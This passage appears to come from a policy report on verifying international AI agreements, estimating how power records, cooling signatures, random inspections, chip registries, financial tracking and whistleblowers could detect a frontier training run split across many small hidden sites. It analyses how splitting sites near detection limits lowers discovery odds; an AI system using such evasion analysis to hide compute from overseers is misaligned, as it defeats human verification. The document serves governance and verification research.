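In a commercial building, the same load could be below average. US commercial customers use about 180 GW, and the country has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so the average is about 30 kW per building. The thresholds in British Columbia and Sacramento were slightly more than three times an average household's use. The same multiple of the average commercial building's use would be almost 100 kW. The 25 kW site would be far below that threshold, and the 100 kW site would only just reach it.

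Average power use is also a less useful benchmark for businesses than for homes, because a small office and a hospital can differ a thousandfold. British Columbia's disclosure law concentrated on residential areas because it was hard to tell how much power was normal for farms and other rural users, according to a 2006 news report reposted by the Media Awareness Project as *Power Pigs Pointed Out*.

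Sacramento's police occasionally asked about businesses. Two requests in the log, from 2015 and 2016, cover "houses/warehouses" that used more than 5,000 kWh a month. That is an average of only 7 kW, less than a third of what a restaurant uses, so police would have learned little from a warehouse exceeding it. A utility could set a different threshold for each type of business, but it would then depend on customers to describe their businesses truthfully.

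A training site also lacks the daily lighting cycle that helped SMUD's analysts narrow their lists. Growers' neighbors could notice strange smells and covered windows, but people near a small server room in an industrial area would have less reason to complain. Tips about training sites would more likely come from employees and suppliers.

Investigating even a short list of suspicious buildings takes a lot of work. Diplock and colleagues cite an estimate that one dedicated police investigator in Surrey could handle 21.5 grow operations a year. At that rate, checking the more than 10,000 buildings flagged in the earlier example of a search for 100 kW sites would keep about 480 investigators busy for a year. A quick visit could rule out many of them, but when leads outnumber investigators, some leads don't get a full investigation. Police in British Columbia fully investigated 91% of reported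 grow operations in 1997, but only 52% in 2003.

Finding one site may not lead quickly to the rest. More than 100 grow houses operated in Maine at one point, with similar buildings, lamps and climate controls. A federal prosecutor told the Associated Press that investigators still had trouble connecting them to a single criminal organization, because the houses were not linked the way franchises are. The sites of a split training run, however, would have to exchange data with one another, which independent growers don't need to do.

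## Combining weak evidence across many sites

A search that would probably miss any one site can still find part of a split run, because the verifier gets a separate chance at each site. Suppose a verifier has a chance *p* of finding any given site within a year. If success at one site doesn't depend on success at another, the chance of finding at least one of *N* sites is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With 100 sites and a 1% chance at each, this is 63% in one year and 87% in two.

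### How fast the signature has to fade

When *p* is small, the chance of finding at least one site within a year depends almost entirely on *p* × *N*, the number of sites the verifier can expect to find in that time. Splitting a run therefore makes discovery less likely only if *p* falls faster than the number of sites rises. The table gives the chance of discovery, starting with 10 sites and a 10% chance of finding each one.

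| Change in *p* for every tenfold rise in sites | 10 sites | 100 sites | 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a factor of 3.2 | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Falls by a factor of 10 | 65% | 63% | 63% |
| Falls by a factor of 100 | 65% | 10% | 1% |

Which row applies depends on the search method. Splitting sites can sharply reduce *p* when their loads are near an instrument's detection limit. In the feeder example, a new 450 kW load was well above the random variation and a 100 kW load was not, so dividing each site into four or five could reduce *p* from near certainty to almost zero. A landlord or an electrician, however, is probably about as likely to report a 100 kW site as a 450 kW one, so *p* changes little for tips from people, and using more sites raises the overall risk of detection.

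The formula's weakest assumption is that detections at different sites are independent. One operator would probably equip all its sites in much the same way, so a method that fails at one could fail at all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the search can't detect the operator's design, and otherwise the verifier has a 2% chance of detecting each site per year. The average chance per site is still 1%, but the chance of finding at least one of 100 sites in the first year falls from 63% to 43%. It can never exceed 50%, however long the search lasts. If the method can't detect the design, repeating the search won't help, but a different method might.

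### Two clues about the same building

A verifier can also combine clues about a single building. The strength of a clue is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of training sites with the clue / share of other buildings with the clue

If two clues are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂

Koopmanschap and Barten treat power records and visual inspection as independent. A data center may draw an unusual amount of power even if it looks like an ordinary building, or look odd from above even if its power use is unremarkable.

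For example, the 45 MW run split among 450 sites of 100 kW each would be hidden among about 500,000 US buildings that average more than 50 kW. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* cites a national building model with 492,000 such buildings. The power clue is a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month, which only 0.8% of 796 buildings with published meter data had.

The other clue is too much cooling for the building's floor area. Nobody seems to have measured how common that is, so the example uses the share of smaller commercial buildings with a cooling tower, 3%, instead. It also assumes that 90% of the training sites show the power clue and 60% show the cooling clue.

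The likelihood ratios are then 0.9 / 0.008, or about 113, and 0.6 / 0.03, or 20. Together they multiply the odds by 2,250, raising them from about 1:1,110 to about 2:1.

| Clue | Training sites flagged | Other buildings flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power only | 405 | 4,000 | 9% |
| Cooling only | 270 | 15,000 | 2% |
| Both | 243 | 120 | 67% |

Requiring both clues misses 207 of the 450 sites, which is acceptable if the verifier needs to find only one site. But the two clues are probably not independent. Electricity becomes heat, so a cold store or a telephone exchange with a heavy, constant load also needs a lot of cooling. If 30% of the other buildings with steady loads had unusual cooling, instead of 3%, the verifier would flag about 1,200 of them, and only 17% of all flagged buildings would be training sites.

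The 0.8% figure is also uncertain, since it represents six buildings in a sample that doesn't reflect the national mix. In the national model, only about eight of the 492,000 buildings had such a steady load, but a model may leave out unusual businesses. The example also assumes that each training site has its own meter and building. Both clues weaken when the servers occupy part of a larger business.

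### Random inspections

For sites inside larger businesses, *Detection of dark compute* calculates how many random inspections would find at least one. If *M* businesses are large enough to hide a site, the number of inspections needed is

*k* = *M* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*N*)] / *d*

Here *g* is the chance of success the inspectors want, and *d* is the chance that a visit to the right building finds the servers. The formula works as long as inspectors don't need to visit the same building twice.

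A two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 sites of 16 H100s. That is about half the 250 sites calculated earlier, because the paper assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic. The United States has about 235,000 possible hosts for sites of that size. Inspectors would have to make about 2,650 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one training site if every visit to a building with a site detected it, and 5,300 if half did. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

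If the same run used a single site of 2,048 chips, about 330 visits a year would be enough, because fewer than 1,000 businesses could hide it. Splitting the run multiplies the number of sites by 131 but multiplies the number of possible hosts by even more, so inspectors need eight times as many visits in this comparison.

Inspectors who didn't know the size of the sites would need about 6,750 visits a year to cover all the possibilities. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs fewer sites, they would need about 40,000. These figures assume that utility records have already ruled out every site that makes up a larger share of its host's load. In the paper's test, a very simple screening method missed enough of those sites to nearly double the number of visits. Repeat visits would help less than the formula implies, since different inspectors may well make the same mistake about the same room.

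Inspections on this scale are realistic only for a government on its own territory. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia could inspect each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. With 18 random visits a year for two years, a foreign verifier would have about a 2% chance of finding one of the 131 sites. If the verifier instead had a list on which 17% of the buildings were real sites, as in the example with dependent clues, 18 visits would give it about a 97% chance. But a foreign verifier would need the other government's meter records to make such a list.

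The right target for *g* depends on the violator's incentives. A rational violator goes ahead only if the chance of discovery is below

gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain equals the penalty, a 50% chance of discovery is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%. Governments would probably disagree about these values, as they did when they negotiated a nuclear test ban in 1963. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many inspections to allow. Each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. They failed to agree, and the treaty left out underground tests.

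### What one discovered site reveals

Finding one site does not by itself stop the run. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of being found in the first year, the verifier can expect to find one, and the operator would lose 1% of its computing power. Rahman points out that newer training methods let a run continue after it loses a site. Inspectors who suspect a network should therefore visit the sites at the same time instead of one by one.

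Finding one site may not prove that a larger run exists, because its owner can claim to be using the chips for something else. Two sites with the same equipment and the same supplier would be harder to explain. The chance of finding at least two of the 100 sites is 26% in the first year and 59% over two years, again assuming that each site is found independently of the others.

Inspecting one site may lead to the rest, depending on what inspectors find inside. MIRI thinks an inspection might find evidence that exposes the whole operation even if the operator disguises the network traffic. Business records could also link the sites. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong named after anti-money-laundering checks, proposes combining data on building permits, leases, electricity, water, job advertisements and satellite images into one network of connected companies.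 A company that leased a dozen small warehouses and upgraded the cooling in each could stand out there even if no single warehouse did.

### Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment by site size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW, and much harder to detect below that. The table combines their ratings for satellites, aircraft and power records.

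| H100-equivalents at the site | If nobody hides the site | If the operator actively hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | All three work | All three work partly |
| 10,000 | Satellites and aircraft work; power records work partly | None works |
| 1,000 | Aircraft and power records work partly | None works |
| 100 | None works | None works |

They therefore can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be hard to hide. The 10,000 figure isn't a firm lower limit, because it is based on the single classifier test described earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether better combinations of methods could detect smaller sites.

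Rahman is less hopeful, and concludes that electrical and thermal searches would not find sites smaller than the regulator's monitoring threshold. But *Detection of dark compute* argues that if a government can trust its own utilities' data, even a 25 kW site on its own meter would usually stand out, because so few businesses have such a steady load.

The papers disagree partly because they count different things. Koopmanschap and Barten compare a 100 kW site with millions of mid-size customers. If 0.8% of the 492,000 buildings above 50 kW have a load factor above 0.9, only about 4,000 would resemble the site in both size and load factor, far fewer than the 200,000 steady loads assumed in the earlier false-alarm example. Their rating for power records at 100 H100-equivalents is therefore probably too pessimistic for a domestic search, provided the site has its own meter. It is more reasonable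 for a foreign verifier or a site inside a larger business.

Koopmanschap and Barten also set a stricter standard of success than *Detection of dark compute*. They want to find every facility above the threshold, whereas *Detection of dark compute* counts a search as successful if it finds one site of a run. A method could easily meet the looser standard without meeting the stricter one.

### Tracking chips, people and money

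Koopmanschap and Barten rate information gathering, which includes sales records, permits and human sources, as partly effective even at 100 H100-equivalents if nobody hides the site. None of the three physical methods gets that rating at this size. Rahman also relies mainly on non-physical evidence, and rates six measures against split training runs:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
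|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory at unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

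These are Rahman's qualitative judgments, not measured detection rates. A chip registry ranks well partly because split training is inefficient and needs more chips, so more chips would have to be missing from the records. The location checks would time a chip's replies to nearby servers, which limits how far away the chip can be because a signal can't travel faster than light. But operators can't add this feature to many of the chips already in use.

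Rahman also thinks financial records are very well suited to the task. Banks already look for customers who split large payments into amounts too small to report, and investigators could look for chip purchases that follow the same pattern. This should work best against private buyers in market economies, because a government can pay for chips from a secret budget.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power and other physical quantities. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images, financial audits, and inspections for undeclared clusters as supplements, because each is limited or can be evaded. To find chips outside declared data centers,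 it recommends checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from the factory until they are destroyed.

The paper also warns that a violator will choose the weakest part of the system. Excellent monitoring inside declared data centers does not protect against a hidden one. Nuclear verification gives some reason for optimism about systems that combine several methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* reports no known major failures for the strongest system in each of three types of treaty, although those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker earlier systems missed major violations.

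Utilities depend heavily on people to detect electricity theft. According to *Detection of dark compute*, data analysis produced only 8% of the leads at five British energy suppliers in 2013. Meter readers produced 26%, and tip-offs, police and other sources produced 24%. Smart meters have probably raised the share from data analysis since then.

A physical measurement can help confirm or reject a tip about a building. The Spanish utility Endesa made 17,500 inspections in 2024 after tips from the public and found theft in about 20% of them. Suppose tips about training sites were equally reliable and 90% of real sites had a steady load. Suppose also that 25% of wrongly reported buildings had one, since people tend to report places that seem unusual. A steady load would then raise the chance that the tip was right from 20% to 47%, and an ordinary daily cycle would lower it to 3%, so in this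 example the measurement is more useful for ruling out a building than for confirming that it is a training site.

Analysts can check documents against satellite images in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists found inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images of the Ajman and Memphis sites, and concluded that analysts shouldn't rely on official timelines, permits and company statements alone.

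### Could such a run stay secret anyway?

Some researchers think verifiers worry too much about small signatures, because a large split run would be hard to keep secret for other reasons. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists concentration in a few companies among the features that make computing power suitable for verification.

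The Transformer article also argues that linking many sites would require large, visible fiber-optic projects. This argument is less convincing for low-communication training, since participants trained Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs less communication and could make split training easier.

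Cost makes large runs harder to hide, but not smaller ones. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on sites below the MIRI draft's threshold would need about $3.8 billion of hardware. Few private organizations could spend that much without anyone noticing. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, the level the draft would ban, would cost less than $2 million, which many companies could afford.

Staffing is harder to judge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many people who built or maintained the data centers. It predicts that automation will reduce these numbers. MIRI predicts that a secret run would need tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians, so it considers long-term secrecy highly unlikely. *Detection of dark compute* estimates that one or two full-time technicians could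 maintain 131 sites close together, though electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice something.

The formula for many sites also applies to people. If each of 300 people had a 1% chance of reporting the run in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With only two people, it would be 2%. But many of the 300 might not understand what they had seen, and a shared fear of punishment could keep them all silent. This problem is worse when the violator is a state, which can restrict what its workers say and whom they meet. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programs high against private groups but low against states.
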